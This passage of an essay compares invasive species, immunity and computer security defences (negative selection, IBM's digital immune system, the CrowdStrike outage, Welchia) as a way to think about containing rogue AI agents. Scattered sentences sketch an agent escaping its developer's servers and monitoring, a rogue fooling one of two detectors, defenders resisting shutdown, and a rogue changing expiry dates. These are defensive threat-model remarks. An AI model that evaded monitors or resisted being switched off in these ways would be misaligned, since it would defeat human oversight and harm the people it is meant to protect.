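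A defence that limits invaders but rarely excludes them is useful against weeds, because a few weeds do little damage, but much less useful if a single successful invader can ruin the host. As with infections, small chances add up. If each introduction has a 0.1 per cent chance of success, 1,000 independent introductions give about a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. Under the tens rule, the chance per introduction is 1 per cent, ten times as high. Roy and colleagues note that some of the worst invaders arrived many times and by several routes.

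### The brown tree snake on Guam

The brown tree snake reached Guam, an American island in the western Pacific, in the mid-1940s, probably hidden in military cargo. *Effects of an invasive predator cascade to plants via mutualism disruption* (Rogers, Buhle and colleagues, 2017) reports that the snake eliminated 10 of the island's 12 native forest bird species and left the other two too rare to play their former role in the forest. Biologists at first suspected disease or pesticides. Julie Savidge published strong evidence that the snake was responsible in 1987, about forty years after it arrived.

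Like the predatory snail *Euglandina* on Moorea, the snake had other food, including lizards and small mammals, so it stayed common enough to hunt the last birds.

About 70 per cent of Guam's tree species have fleshy fruit suited to birds, and the loss of the birds has affected the trees. Rogers and colleagues studied two of these species on Guam and on three nearby islands that still have their birds. Seeds that had probably passed through a bird were two to four times as likely to germinate as seeds in whole fruit. Birds also carried seeds away from the parent tree, and seedlings survive better farther from it. On Guam, 94 per cent of the seeds of the tree *Psychotria mariana* landed under the parent's canopy. They travelled 0.73 metres on average, compared with 5.37 metres on the other islands.

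The researchers combined these effects in a model and estimated that losing the birds had cut the number of new seedlings by 61 to 92 per cent. Introduced deer and pigs also eat seedlings on Guam, so the researchers calculated the effect of losing the birds separately instead of just comparing seedling numbers between islands. In *Natural Experiment Demonstrates That Bird Loss Leads to Cessation of Dispersal*, Caves, Jennings and colleagues (2013) found that native seeds no longer move from intact forest to land that people have cleared or degraded.

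Five bird species once ate the fruit of these two trees, so the forest might have coped with losing any one of those species. But all five were vulnerable to the same snake. Using AI monitors from several companies would help just as little if one method of attack worked against them all.

### The fungus that killed frogs

Chytridiomycosis is a skin disease of amphibians caused by two species of fungus, both of which probably came from Asia and spread with human help. Scheele, Pasmans and colleagues (2019), in *Amphibian fungal panzootic causes catastrophic and ongoing loss of biodiversity*, linked the disease to the decline of at least 501 species, about 6.5 per cent of all described amphibians. Of these, they counted 90 as confirmed or presumed extinct in the wild, and another 124 had lost more than 90 per cent of their numbers. The declines peaked in the 1980s, but scientists did not identify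 the first fungus until 1998.

The myxoma virus became milder in Australia partly because it needed living rabbits to spread, but the main fungus that kills amphibians has remained highly virulent. It infects many species, persists in those that tolerate it, and survives in the environment, so it can keep killing a vulnerable species until none are left. Of the 292 surviving amphibian species with known population trends, only 60 showed signs of recovery, usually a small increase in a few populations.

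Lambert, Womack and colleagues (2020) disputed the total of 501. When they tried to reproduce the ratings that Scheele's team had given to the evidence for each species, more than half changed, many from several lines of evidence to expert opinion alone. In the published data table, 22 per cent of the relevant cells were blank or unclear. For 21 species rated as having stronger evidence, the only reference was a single survey of expert opinion. The critics agreed that the disease had harmed amphibians, but they thought Scheele's paper had not shown which species it had affected or how many.

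Scheele's team defended the count in *Response to Comment on “Amphibian fungal panzootic causes catastrophic and ongoing loss of biodiversity”* (2020). They had drawn on 454 references and on experts who knew the animals, and the disputed columns contained only part of that evidence. They argued that the critics' narrower method had cast doubt even on some of the best-documented declines. They also defended using studies from before 1998 that had attributed declines to other causes. For example, a 1989 paper recorded that Australia's corroboree frogs declined during a drought, and later research showed that the fungus was involved.

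The critics were right that outsiders should be able to check each rating, and the reply does not fully solve that problem. But a missing entry in a table does not show that a frog died of something else. Even if the true number were half as large, the disease would have caused declines in far more species than white-nose syndrome, which has affected six bat species, or West Nile virus, which has affected 23 bird species.

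### Naive prey and missing enemies

Naive prey are animals that fail to recognise or resist a predator because their ancestors never met one like it. Guam's forest birds, for example, had evolved without a bird-eating snake. In 2007 Pälvi Salo and colleagues combined the results of 80 field experiments that varied the number of predators, and found that alien predators had about twice the effect on prey that native ones did. Much of the difference came from Australia, where introduced foxes and cats have been especially destructive.

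Native animals can learn to avoid an invader if enough of them survive the first encounters. Biologists in northern Australia fed captive quolls small dead cane toads containing a chemical that made the quolls sick. After release, these quolls survived longer among living toads than untrained quolls. Developers could similarly train AI defenders on disabled copies of known attacks, but the defenders would still be unprepared for a new kind of attack.

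According to the enemy release hypothesis, a species can also flourish in a new place because its usual predators, parasites and diseases are missing. In 2003 Charles Mitchell and Alison Power compared the diseases of 473 European plant species at home and in the United States, where they had naturalised. On average, each species had 84 per cent fewer kinds of fungus and 24 per cent fewer kinds of virus in its new range.

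Losing old enemies doesn't guarantee success, because new ones can replace them. Levine and colleagues found that resident plant-eaters held back alien plants as effectively as resident competitors did, which the hypothesis doesn't predict. Jeschke and colleagues nevertheless found the hypothesis better supported than the claim that diversity protects a community. An AI agent that escaped from its developer's servers would similarly leave behind the monitoring and access controls designed for it. Its spread would then depend on the defences of the systems it entered.

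### Extinctions and mass extinctions

Roy and colleagues found that invasive species contributed to 60 per cent of recorded global extinctions of animals and plants, and were the only cause of 16 per cent. Of the extinctions they mainly caused, 90 per cent happened on islands. Local extinctions, in which a species disappears from one place but survives elsewhere, are more common. YubaNet's *Invasive alien species pose major global threats to nature* reports that at least 218 invasive species have caused more than 1,200 local extinctions.

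These losses are severe, but they fall short of a mass extinction, which palaeontologists usually define as the loss of about three-quarters of the world's species in a geologically short time. Several of the birds that vanished from Guam survive on other islands or in captivity. Even if Scheele's team was right that 90 amphibian species are extinct, that is only about 1.2 per cent of those described.

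The record on continents is therefore better evidence for containment than the record on islands, but it doesn't show whether human society is more like a continent or an island. Continents are large and contain many separate communities, so an invader that destroys one may never reach the others. But computer networks connect most of the world, and a rogue agent could cross them in seconds.

Stopping invaders has also depended largely on people. Roy and colleagues call prevention and preparedness the most cost-effective options, and report that prevention has worked particularly well on islands. At sea, most attempts to eradicate or contain an invader have failed. Weak border checks in one country also undermine those of its neighbours, so when countries cooperate loosely, the least careful one may limit how safe the others can be.

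### Humans as an invader

Humans may be the most destructive invasive species. In a 2004 review, the palaeontologist Anthony Barnosky and colleagues estimated that 50,000 years ago the continents had more than 150 genera (groups of closely related species) of animals heavier than 44 kilograms. By 10,000 years ago at least 97 were gone, including mammoths and giant ground sloths. North America lost about 70 per cent of its large mammal genera, while Africa lost about 20 per cent. African animals had evolved alongside human hunters and North American animals had not, which would explain the difference.

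Researchers still disagree about how much of this people caused. Christopher Sandom and colleagues (2014) found that losses around the world matched the spread of humans much better than they matched changes in climate. In North America, however, people arrived during the major climate changes at the end of the last ice age. Mathew Stewart and colleagues (2021) found that the number of large animals there followed temperature rather than human population. Archaeologists have found convincing evidence of hunting for only a few of the extinct American genera.

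New Zealand is a clearer case. Its nine species of moa, large flightless birds, had survived the ice ages but disappeared within about two centuries of people settling there around 1300.

Hunters would not have needed to kill many animals each year, because large animals breed slowly. If a population can grow by 5 per cent a year and hunters kill 6 per cent, it shrinks by about 1 per cent a year. At that rate, 10,000 animals would fall to ten in about 690 years, too slowly for any generation of hunters to notice much change.

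Human hunters resemble a capable rogue AI more closely than a snake or a fungus does. They improved their weapons and methods by learning, far faster than their prey could evolve, and no other species or combination of species contained them. The parallel is weaker for the defenders, because AI defenders, unlike mammoths, could learn too.

Even these losses would not meet the usual definition of a mass extinction, since large animals are a tiny share of all species. Some writers consider cyanobacteria, microbes that release oxygen as waste, a better candidate for having caused one. That oxygen began to build up in the atmosphere about 2.4 billion years ago. Oxygen is poisonous to many microbes that evolved without it, and popular accounts often say the buildup caused a mass extinction.

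Nobody has direct evidence that the rise in oxygen caused a mass extinction. Microbes rarely leave fossils that identify their species, and many that cannot tolerate oxygen still live in mud and in animals' guts. In 2019 Malcolm Hodgskiss and colleagues inferred from minerals in subarctic Canada that the productivity of life on Earth fell by more than 80 per cent around two billion years ago. But that collapse came at the end of the long rise in oxygen, and a fall in productivity is not a measure of how many species died out. There is firmer support for the lesson that an organism can transform the whole planet through a by-product, without attacking anything.

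### How much disturbance an ecosystem can absorb

In *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems* (1973), the Canadian ecologist C. S. Holling distinguished two properties that people often confuse. Stability is the ability to return to equilibrium after a temporary disturbance, and a system that returns faster is more stable. Resilience is the ability to absorb change and persist.

His example was the spruce budworm, a moth whose caterpillars eat conifers in eastern Canada. In occasional outbreaks, they kill most of the mature balsam fir over large areas. Spruce and birch survive better, and young fir then grows back among them. Without the outbreaks, fir would tend to crowd out the other trees. The populations swing too widely to be stable in Holling's sense, but the forest as a whole persists, even though most of its mature fir die in an outbreak.

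Quick recovery from small disturbances is weak evidence of resilience. Suppose a population settles at 100 animals but dies out if it falls below 20, because the survivors can't find mates. It may recover within a year from losing five animals, or even fifty, but those recoveries would not show that losing 81 would be fatal. Similarly, rapid recovery from many small AI incidents would not show how large an incident society could survive.

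Resilience can also make a harmful shift hard to reverse. Guam's forest now has snakes and no birds, and it is hard to change back. Rogers and colleagues judged that removing the snake from the whole island was not feasible, but they thought fences and traps could clear smaller areas for birds to return.

### Whether diversity makes a community stable

Elton and many ecologists after him assumed that a community with more species would be more stable. In 1972 the physicist and ecologist Robert May tested the idea mathematically in *Will a Large Complex System be Stable?* He imagined a community at equilibrium in which each species, left alone, would recover from a small disturbance at a rate of 1. He then linked the species at random. A large community of this kind is almost certain to be stable if

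σ × √(n × C) < 1

and almost certain to be unstable if the left side is greater than 1. Here n is the number of species, and C is the connectance, the share of possible links that actually exist. The interaction strength, σ, measures how strongly linked species typically affect one another.

The square root comes from adding up random effects. Each species responds to about n × C others. Some increase its numbers and some reduce them, so their effects partly cancel, and the typical total is σ × √(n × C). When that total exceeds the species' own tendency to recover, a small disturbance can grow as it spreads through the community.

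In May's model, a community of 100 species with a connectance of 0.1 is stable only if σ is below 0.32. With 400 species at the same connectance, the limit falls to 0.16. Greater diversity therefore makes stability harder to achieve in the model unless the links between species become weaker or fewer.

Later ecologists replied that real communities are not random. In 1981 Peter Yodzis found that models based on the structure of real food webs were stable much more often than random ones. Kevin McCann, Alan Hastings and Gary Huxel showed in 1998 that many weak links can damp the population swings that a few strong links cause.

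Stefano Allesina and Si Tang (2012) worked out how the kind of link changes May's limit. When one species eats another, the predator gains and the prey loses, and these opposite effects tend to correct a disturbance. If all links are of this kind and their strengths follow a bell curve, the permitted strength is about 2.75 times as high:

| Species | Limit on σ, random links | Limit on σ, predator and prey links only |
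|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.32 | 0.87 |
| 400 | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| 1,600 | 0.08 | 0.22 |

The limit still halves whenever the number of species quadruples. May's result therefore holds in a weaker form, and a community's stability depends on its structure as well as its size. Adding AI agents could similarly make a population less stable if each new agent exchanged messages with many others and reacted strongly to them.

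Field experiments point to a different benefit of diversity, steadier total growth. In Minnesota, David Tilman, Peter Reich and Johannes Knops sowed grassland plots with between one and 16 species and measured their growth for a decade. They reported in 2006 that total growth varied less from year to year in the more diverse plots, because some species did well when others did badly, but that the growth of individual species varied more. Similarly, an economy with many AI systems might keep up its total output while some of its members collapsed. People could be among those members, so they need a defence that protects them in particular.

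## Computer defences modelled on immunity

Programmers have been copying the immune system since the early 1990s. Their results test the containment argument more directly than the examples of rabbits or beetles, because the defenders are programs, as AI defenders would be, and because people who write computer viruses, unlike pathogens, plan their attacks.

### Negative selection

In *Self-Nonself Discrimination in a Computer* (1994), Forrest, Perelson and colleagues turned the thymus's test for self-reactive T cells into a method for detecting changes to computer files. The lead author is the computer scientist Stephanie Forrest, not the David Forrest who wrote about nanotechnology. The method, called negative selection, has four steps.

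1. Cut the data to be protected into strings of equal length.
2. Generate random strings of the same length.
3. Discard every random string that matches any of the data, and keep the rest as detectors.
4. Compare the data with the detectors at regular intervals. No detector matched the original data, so a match means that something has changed.

Two strings match if they agree in at least r consecutive positions. Suppose the data are 1011, 0111, 0011 and 0000, and r is 2. The random string 1000 agrees with 0000 in its last three positions, so the program discards it. The string 1101 matches none of the four, so it becomes a detector. If a virus later changes 0000 to 0100, the new string agrees with 1101 in the second and third positions and sets off an alarm.

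In this example, 1101 is the only possible detector. It catches eight of the 12 strings that are not in the data. Researchers call the other four, such as 0010, holes. Any detector that matched one of them would also match the data, so the program would have discarded it. An intruder whose string is a hole therefore goes unnoticed, however long the program keeps generating detectors.

For longer strings, the chance that two random ones match is about

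P_M = m^(−r) × [(l − r)(m − 1)/m + 1],

where m is the number of symbols in the alphabet and l the length of the strings. For binary strings of 32 digits and an r of 8, P_M is about 0.05. The number of detectors needed is then

N_R = −ln(P_f)/P_M,

where P_f is the chance of missing a random change. To miss only one change in ten, the program needs 46 detectors, and this number doesn't depend on how much data they protect. But more data means that more of the random strings match something and have to go. To end up with N_R detectors, the program has to generate about

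N_R/(1 − P_M)^N_S

random strings, where N_S is the number of strings in the data. For eight data strings, Forrest and colleagues needed 69 random strings on average. For 128, which is only half a kilobyte of data, they needed 34,915. By the same formula, 256 data strings would take about 25 million. A stricter matching rule prevents this explosion, but each detector then covers less, and the number of detectors has to grow with the data.

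Each computer generates its own detectors, so an attacker who evades one set still faces different ones on other computers. If each set misses a tenth of changes, five independent sets will all miss the same change once in 100,000 times.

The researchers tested the method on a real virus, a simple one called Timid, by infecting a file from the DOS operating system. Two detectors found the infection in 73 per cent of trials, and ten found it every time. Smaller changes were harder to detect. When only one instruction in a program changed, 50 detectors missed it 62 per cent of the time.

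Negative selection needs data that are clean at the start and rarely change, and it can't detect deletions. Forrest and colleagues also pointed out that a virus assembled from pieces of the protected program could escape detection, though they thought such a virus would be hard to build. A rogue agent running on an unmodified copy of a trusted AI model would escape detection without effort.

### From files to networks

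Hofmeyr (1999), in *An Immunological Model of Distributed Detection and Its Application to Computer Security*, applied negative selection to a computer network. "Self" meant the connections the computers normally made, and a detector looked for unusual ones. The system, later known as LISYS, detected real intrusions with less than one false alarm a day and used at most five kilobytes on each computer.

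Hofmeyr used further ideas from immunology to reduce false alarms. A detector had to match several times within a limited period before it raised an alarm. The detectors worked without central control, but a human operator had to confirm each alarm, and a detector that received no confirmation was deleted. This confirmation imitates the second signal that a T cell needs before it attacks.

In *Revisiting LISYS*, Balthrop, Forrest and Glickman tested a simplified version of LISYS on a network with six internal computers. They report that it detected two of the five simulated attacks in one group. It also flagged a full port scan, in which an attacker tries a computer's connection points one after another. LISYS looked only at the packet of data that opens each connection. According to an informal survey they cite, even a perfect detector with that restriction would catch at most about 40 per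 cent of the common kinds of attack. They acknowledged that immune-inspired research had not yet produced an industrial-strength system.

### Why the method scaled badly

In *An Evaluation of Negative Selection in an Artificial Immune System*, Kim and Bentley looked at more of the traffic, describing each connection by 33 features, such as its duration and number of packets, with ten possible values for each. With r set to 4, their program ran for a day without producing a valid detector. It took about 70 seconds to make each detector when r was raised to 9. The 1,000 detectors it had after 20 hours caught less than 16 per cent of each kind of intrusion and wrongly flagged nearly 13 per cent of normal connections.

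Kim and Bentley calculated that catching 80 per cent would take 643,775,165 detectors and about 1,429 years. With their stated settings, the 1994 formula gives about 71 million detectors and 160 years, which is still impractical. The data covered no more than 20 minutes of traffic.

Balthrop and colleagues replied that this failure came from one particular way of describing the traffic. With ten possible values for each feature, lowering r by one makes a detector match about ten times as many strings, so a detector with r = 4 matches roughly 100,000 times as many as one with r = 9. Kim and Bentley had tested one setting that was far too broad and another that was far too narrow. This is a fair criticism of the experiment, but it doesn't show that a setting in between would have worked.

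Stronger evidence against negative selection came from Thomas Stibor, who had begun his doctoral research hoping to build a working system with it. Stibor, Timmis and Eckert judged in *On the Appropriateness of Negative Selection defined over Hamming Shape-Space* (2005) that researchers had copied the principle from biology too naively. Stibor's thesis, *On the Appropriateness of Negative Selection for Anomaly Detection* (2006), explained that narrow detectors are too numerous to generate and store, while broad ones leave too many holes.

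Stibor also tested a version whose detectors are spheres in a space with one dimension for each feature. On data with 41 features, the program stopped after making an average of 1.4 detectors and caught very few anomalies. Standard statistical methods did well on the same data. With so many features, there are far more ways to be abnormal than normal, so it makes more sense to describe the normal cases than to fill the rest of the space with detectors.

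Negative selection was attractive mainly because it could learn from normal data alone and so catch attacks nobody had seen before. Stibor, Mohr and colleagues (2005) found in *Is Negative Selection Appropriate for Anomaly Detection?* that the sphere version also needed examples of anomalies to become accurate. One of the statistical methods, the one-class support vector machine, needed only normal examples.

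The body can rely on random detectors partly because it has hundreds of billions of T cells and because those cells inspect short protein fragments, often about nine amino acids long. An AI agent's behaviour doesn't come in short pieces of a standard length, so random detectors would probably cover an even smaller share of it than they did of Kim and Bentley's network traffic.

### IBM's digital immune system

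In 1995 Jeffrey Kephart and his colleagues at IBM, starting from the same analogy, suggested that an infected computer could send its neighbours a warning and the cure, and that any infected neighbour would do the same. But the digital immune system that IBM built in the late 1990s worked through a central laboratory.

A program on each computer looked for signs of an unknown virus. When it found a suspicious file, it sent a copy through the company's own administrative computer to IBM's laboratory. There, an automated system ran the file on an isolated machine full of decoy programs for the virus to infect. By comparing the infected decoys with clean ones, the system worked out which code belonged to the virus, how to recognise it and how to remove it. After testing the cure, the laboratory sent it to the computer that had reported the virus and then to other customers. Human analysts handled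 the cases where the automated system failed. Symantec, which took over IBM's antivirus business in 1998, later sold a commercial version.

IBM's system also had a form of tolerance. It recognised a virus by its signature, a sequence of bytes, and the software that chose signatures avoided sequences likely to appear in legitimate programs. But this check took place in one laboratory, as T cells are tested in one thymus, so a mistake there could reach every customer.

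Despite its name, IBM's design is closer to public health than to an immune system. In both, a laboratory isolates a virus from the first few cases and develops protection for everyone else. This has a large advantage over bodily immunity, because one computer's infection can protect millions of others, whereas a person who recovers from measles gives nobody else immunity. However, the defence cannot adapt to new viruses if an attacker disables the laboratory or cuts the connection to it.

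Endpoint security, the software that protects individual computers and phones, now follows IBM's plan more than Stephanie Forrest's. Many products send suspicious files to the vendor's servers, run them in isolation and distribute new protection to all customers within minutes or hours. They keep the idea, from Forrest's line of research, of learning what is normal and investigating departures from it, usually with statistical models. Her random detectors, different on every machine, have almost disappeared from commercial products.

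Kim, Bentley and colleagues reported in *Immune System Approaches to Intrusion Detection* (2008) that most commercial systems still looked for known attack patterns, and that systems looking for anomalies raised many false alarms. In the more recent *Challenges in cybersecurity*, Schrom, Kinzig and colleagues, including Forrest, hope to revive the exchange between the two fields but concede that its success stories "are decades old".

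One security company's product may catch a virus that another's misses, but competition between these companies has not produced a distributed defence, because each company runs its own centre and sends the same updates to all its customers. This history suggests that a population of AI defenders may look distributed because it contains millions of separate programs, yet still depend on a handful of organisations for its ability to recognise threats.

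### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose that 10 of 1,000,000 AI agents are rogue. A detector catches 99 per cent of the rogues and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest. It raises about 10 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so only about 1 per cent of its alarms are right. In general, the share of alarms that are right is

p × s/[p × s + (1 − p) × q],

where p is the share of agents that are rogue, s the share of rogues that the detector catches, and q its false positive rate. The computer scientist Stefan Axelsson applied this reasoning to intrusion detection in 1999 and concluded that false alarms would often be what limited a detector's usefulness.

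Lowering the false positive rate would help far more than catching every rogue, which would only raise the number of true alarms from 9.9 to 10. For half the alarms to be right, the false positive rate would have to fall from one in 1,000 to about one in 100,000. Hofmeyr's rate of less than one false alarm a day came from a network of only about 50 computers. At one a day for every 50 computers, a million computers would produce 20,000 false alarms a day.

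If the defence automatically shut down whatever it flagged, it would stop about 100 harmless agents for every rogue. If people first spent ten minutes checking each alarm, one scan of the million agents would create about four weeks' work for one person. Daily scans would keep about 20 people busy, and a rogue agent would keep running until somebody checked its alarm.

A second detector can remove most of the false alarms. If the defence acts only when two detectors agree, and they make their errors independently, the 1,000 false alarms fall to about one, while the true alarms fall only from 9.9 to 9.8. About 91 per cent of the remaining alarms are then right. But if both detectors are copies of one AI model, they may flag the same 1,000 harmless agents, in which case the second adds nothing. A rogue that understood both detectors could also prevent any action by fooling just one of them.

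A defence can also reduce the harm done by its false alarms. Schrom and colleagues describe process Homeostasis, a program from 2000 that imitated the T cell's second signal to reduce false positives. It delayed a suspicious program's requests to the operating system, and the delay grew as the program's behaviour became stranger. A harmless program that behaved oddly for a moment lost a little time, while a persistent attacker almost stopped. AI defenders could similarly restrict a suspicious agent's access to money or computing power before shutting it down, although a short delay would give little protection if the agent could do its damage in one action.

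### McAfee's mistaken identity

On 21 April 2010 the security company McAfee sent its customers an update that identified a healthy Windows file, svchost.exe, as a virus. The file runs many of the operating system's basic services. On computers with one version of Windows XP, McAfee's program quarantined or deleted it, and many of those machines lost their network connections and restarted repeatedly.

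The University of Michigan reported that about 8,000 of its 25,000 computers crashed. Some hospitals in Rhode Island temporarily turned away emergency patients without serious injuries, and an Australian supermarket chain closed some of its shops. McAfee withdrew the update within hours and said a recent change to its testing process had let the faulty file through.

McAfee's error was close to an autoimmune disease, because the program mistook part of its own host for an enemy and attacked it. It also shows that a defence with a low false positive rate can still do widespread damage when the same error is repeated on many machines. The program may have judged thousands of different files correctly that day, but the file it got wrong was on every machine with the affected version of Windows, and the machines couldn't work without it.

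### The CrowdStrike outage

A larger failure began at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, when CrowdStrike, another security company, sent a small file to Windows computers running its Falcon program. The file contained new rules for spotting attackers who misuse named pipes, which programs use to exchange data.

According to CrowdStrike's analysis, Falcon's rules could refer to 21 pieces of information, but the code that ran the rules supplied only 20. Earlier files had accepted any value for the twenty-first, so the mismatch did no harm. The new file required Falcon to check it, so Falcon read past the end of the list into memory it should not have accessed. The program CrowdStrike used to check such files before release was also written for 21 pieces of information.

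When an ordinary program makes this kind of error, Windows closes the program. But part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error stops the entire computer. Security companies run software there because it can monitor more of the system and is harder for attackers to switch off. Falcon also loads early when a computer starts, so many machines crashed again at each restart before they could download a correction.

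CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that it had affected 8.5 million Windows machines, less than 1 per cent of the total, but many of them belonged to airlines, banks and hospitals. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

Technicians had to repair many of the machines one at a time by starting each in a recovery mode and deleting the file. If the disk was encrypted, they usually had to find its recovery key first. CrowdStrike reported that about 99 per cent of its Windows installations were running again by 29 July.

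CrowdStrike has since corrected the mismatch and made Falcon check how much information is available before it reads any. The company now releases such files in stages and lets customers delay them. Microsoft has required security companies in its partner programme to release updates gradually. In 2025 it began giving some of them early access to tools that let security products run outside the kernel, and added a way for Windows to download repairs when a computer can't start normally.

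Releasing updates in stages limits the damage but gives attackers more time. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1 per cent of the affected machines and waited two hours, it might have crashed 85,000 of them instead of 8.5 million. But the other 99 per cent would have gone without the new rules for those two hours, and a threat that doubled every ten minutes would have grown about 4,000-fold. Defenders against a fast rogue AI would be strongly tempted to skip the wait.

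The researchers who tested the antibody TGN1412 also skipped the wait between volunteers, dosing them all within little more than an hour. An official inquiry later recommended leaving enough time between the first people given a risky new drug.

### Where the autoimmune label misleads

Both failures were autoimmune in the broad sense that a defence damaged its own host. Falcon, however, crashed while preparing to look for threats, not because it misidentified Windows as one. It would have crashed even if its rules had perfectly distinguished attackers from legitimate programs. A closer medical comparison is a contaminated vaccine, which harms people regardless of what their immune systems recognise.

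The two failures need different remedies. Negative selection would address McAfee's error, provided that the healthy Windows file was among the samples, because any detector that matched it would be discarded. It would not have helped with CrowdStrike's error, where the remedy was to limit what a broken defender could do to its own machine and how many machines could receive the same fault at once.

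If every computer had different detectors, as Forrest proposed, a bad rule would usually disable only one machine. But all the computers would still run the same code for applying the rules, and a serious bug in that code could stop them all unless the code also differed between machines.

The host also survived both failures partly because people could still get at the machines. Technicians could delete a file from a crashed computer in person, and Falcon did not block them. An AI defender built to resist being switched off by a rogue AI might also resist people trying to repair it.

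## Computer worms released against other worms

A few programmers have released defensive programs that spread by themselves, entering other people's computers without permission to remove something harmful. Most of these programs were worms, which copy themselves from computer to computer over a network. They are the closest software test of the predator model, because they move and multiply much as their targets do.

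The oldest example of one worm released against another did no damage. In the early 1970s Bob Thomas, a programmer at the American company BBN, wrote an experimental program called Creeper. It moved between computers on the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, and displayed a taunting message. Most accounts credit his colleague Ray Tomlinson with Reaper, which followed Creeper through the network and deleted it. Reaper worked, but only a small number of research computers could run either program.

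### Blaster and Welchia

In July 2003 Microsoft published a patch for a serious flaw in Windows. The Blaster worm, which used that flaw, appeared on 11 August. Dacey told a congressional subcommittee that the worm had reportedly infected more than 120,000 computers in its first 36 hours (*Information Security*, 2003).

A week later someone released Welchia, also called Nachi. It entered machines through the same flaw, deleted any copy of Blaster, tried to install Microsoft's patch and restarted the computer. It was set to remove itself in 2004. But each copy searched the network for more machines to enter, and the searches produced so much traffic that other programs could barely communicate.

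On 19 August Air Canada had to check in passengers by hand at airports across the country, according to the Associated Press' *Computer virus hinders Air Canada operations*. CBS News' *New Worms On Cyber-Prowl* reported that Welchia also interfered with the Kentucky state computers that handled food stamps, child support and Medicaid. An executive at the security company Symantec said Welchia was making Blaster harder to clean up because its traffic was overwhelming important servers.

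The US Navy's main internal network had escaped Blaster because its antivirus software recognised that worm. The software did not recognise Welchia, which nearly halted web services on 50,000 PCs, according to Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003). The Navy had been about to install Microsoft's patch, after spending weeks testing it because earlier patches had caused problems. Security companies now release updates in stages for the same reason.

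The Department of Veterans Affairs also coped with Blaster but not with Welchia, according to Nextgov's *Attack of the worms* (2003). Nextgov's *Plugging security holes* (2004) attributes a two-day disruption of the department's network to both worms. A department security official said there was no excuse for the unpatched machines because he had ordered the patch a month earlier.

In September Welchia reached the State Department, which added to the disruption by cutting off part of its network to contain the worm. The system for checking visa applicants against terrorist and criminal records was unavailable from noon to 9 p.m., according to IT World Canada's *State Department visa system disrupted by virus*. A spokeswoman denied that the worm had entered that system, but *Welchia Hits State Department Computers* quotes a spokesperson who said the department had detected it there.

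### A predator model for computer viruses

A year before Welchia, Toyoizumi and Kara (2002), in *Predators*, had warned against a defence of this kind. They pointed out that a program which spreads a cure to every vulnerable machine, infected or not, could flood a network that had no infections at all. They proposed a self-copying program that would multiply only after it had removed a virus, and modelled it with a version of the Lotka-Volterra equations:

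dx/dt = rx − axy

dy/dt = bxy

Here x is the number of infected machines and y the number of predators. Each infected machine infects others at rate r, and a is the share of infected machines that one predator clears per unit time. The predators' multiplication rate, b, equals a times the average number of copies a predator makes after clearing a machine.

Unlike the original equations, these have no term for the death or removal of predators, so the number of predators can only rise. The virus therefore can't recover the way prey do when predators starve. In the model, the predators eliminate it completely.

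Suppose, as in one of the paper's examples, that r is 2 per hour, a and b are both 0.01, and one predator starts against 100 infected machines. Infections rise until there are r/a = 200 predators, when about 960 machines are infected. The virus then dies out, leaving about 1,570 predators. If b is ten times as high, infections peak at only about 190, but about 2,570 predators remain. A designer who wants to stop the virus sooner therefore has to accept more defensive programs on the network.

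Toyoizumi and Kara applied the model to Code Red, a worm that infected more than 359,000 machines within 14 hours in July 2001. They calculated that suitable predators could have held the combined number of worms and predators to about 2,000.

I think this figure is far too optimistic, because it assumes that a is 0.01 per hour, which gives a predator about a 1 per cent chance of finding any particular infected machine within an hour. Code Red searched at random. If each copy could infect two machines an hour out of 359,000, its hourly chance of finding any particular one was about one in 180,000. A predator that searched no better would need 359,000 copies, one for every machine to be protected, before the worm began to decline. Toyoizumi and Kara suggested that predators could follow traces of the virus. That would help, but to reach the assumed rate they would have to search about 1,800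 times as well as the worm did.

Welchia multiplied wherever it found the flaw, so it was not a fair test of their design. A predator that bred only on Blaster would probably have multiplied little inside the Navy's network. But the model leaves out what happens to the predators afterwards. Serban and Hosmer (2002), in *Review of New Security Paradigms 2002 Workshop Papers*, noted that natural predators decline when their prey disappears, but that defensive programs need some other limit to keep them from slowing the network.

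According to the paper, defenders work best without copying themselves if enough of them are present at the start. With more than r/a predators (200 in the example), the best value of b is zero, because the virus declines from the beginning and further copies only add to the load.

### Whether the targets disappeared

Welchia did not eliminate Blaster, which was still active on tens of thousands of local networks a year later. Blaster's activity had started to fall within hours of the first outbreak, before Welchia existed, as people patched or disconnected machines. Paxson (2005), in *Addressing the Threat of Internet Worms*, attributes most of the infections in the Blaster outbreak to Welchia, so on many machines one unwanted program had replaced another.

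Welchia was also hard to remove. Van Dussen, who had tracked the worm since August, estimated in *Nachi/Welchia Aftermath* (2004) that people had cleaned only 20 to 30 per cent of the machines it infected. Traffic returned to normal in January, after the remaining copies reached their expiry date and deleted themselves, which appears to have done more to end the congestion than cleaning by owners.

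But an expiry date also limits how long the defence lasts. In August 2001 a second worm, Code Red 2, began killing the original Code Red. It also put owners at risk by leaving a hidden entrance to each machine, which another worm, Nimda, later searched for. Code Red 2 was programmed to die on 1 October. Paxson's measurements show that, "with its predator gone", the original Code Red then came back.

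The original worm was supposed to stop spreading on the 20th of each month, but it survived partly because machines whose clocks wrongly showed an earlier date kept spreading it and could restart the outbreak. An expiry date on a defensive AI would be similarly unreliable if some copies had the wrong date or if a rogue agent could change it.

### Hajime, Mirai and BrickerBot

Many household devices, such as cameras and routers, connect to the internet with passwords that their owners never change. In 2016 criminals used a program called Mirai to take over such devices and form botnets, which are networks of hijacked machines under remote control. One botnet flooded Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, with up to 1.2 terabits of data a second, making many popular sites unreachable.

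Edwards and Profetis (2016) reported the discovery of a rival worm, Hajime, about two weeks after Mirai's code became public. Hajime entered many of the same devices and then closed some of the routes that Mirai used. According to Symantec's *Hajime worm battles Mirai for control of the Internet of Things* (2017), Hajime regularly displayed a message from its author, who claimed to be "just a white hat, securing some systems". A white hat is a hacker with good intentions.

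Device owners had no way to check that claim. The anonymous author could run commands on any infected device and add new functions at any time, so the owners' safety depended on one person's choice not to use the network for attacks. After researchers published a list of Hajime's bugs and ways to detect it, the author fixed the bugs and the detection methods stopped working. *Measurement and Analysis of Hajime, a Peer-to-peer IoT Botnet*, by Herwig, Harvey and colleagues, reported about 95,000 active copies at the network's height in 2018 and no attacks by the time the paper was published in 2019.

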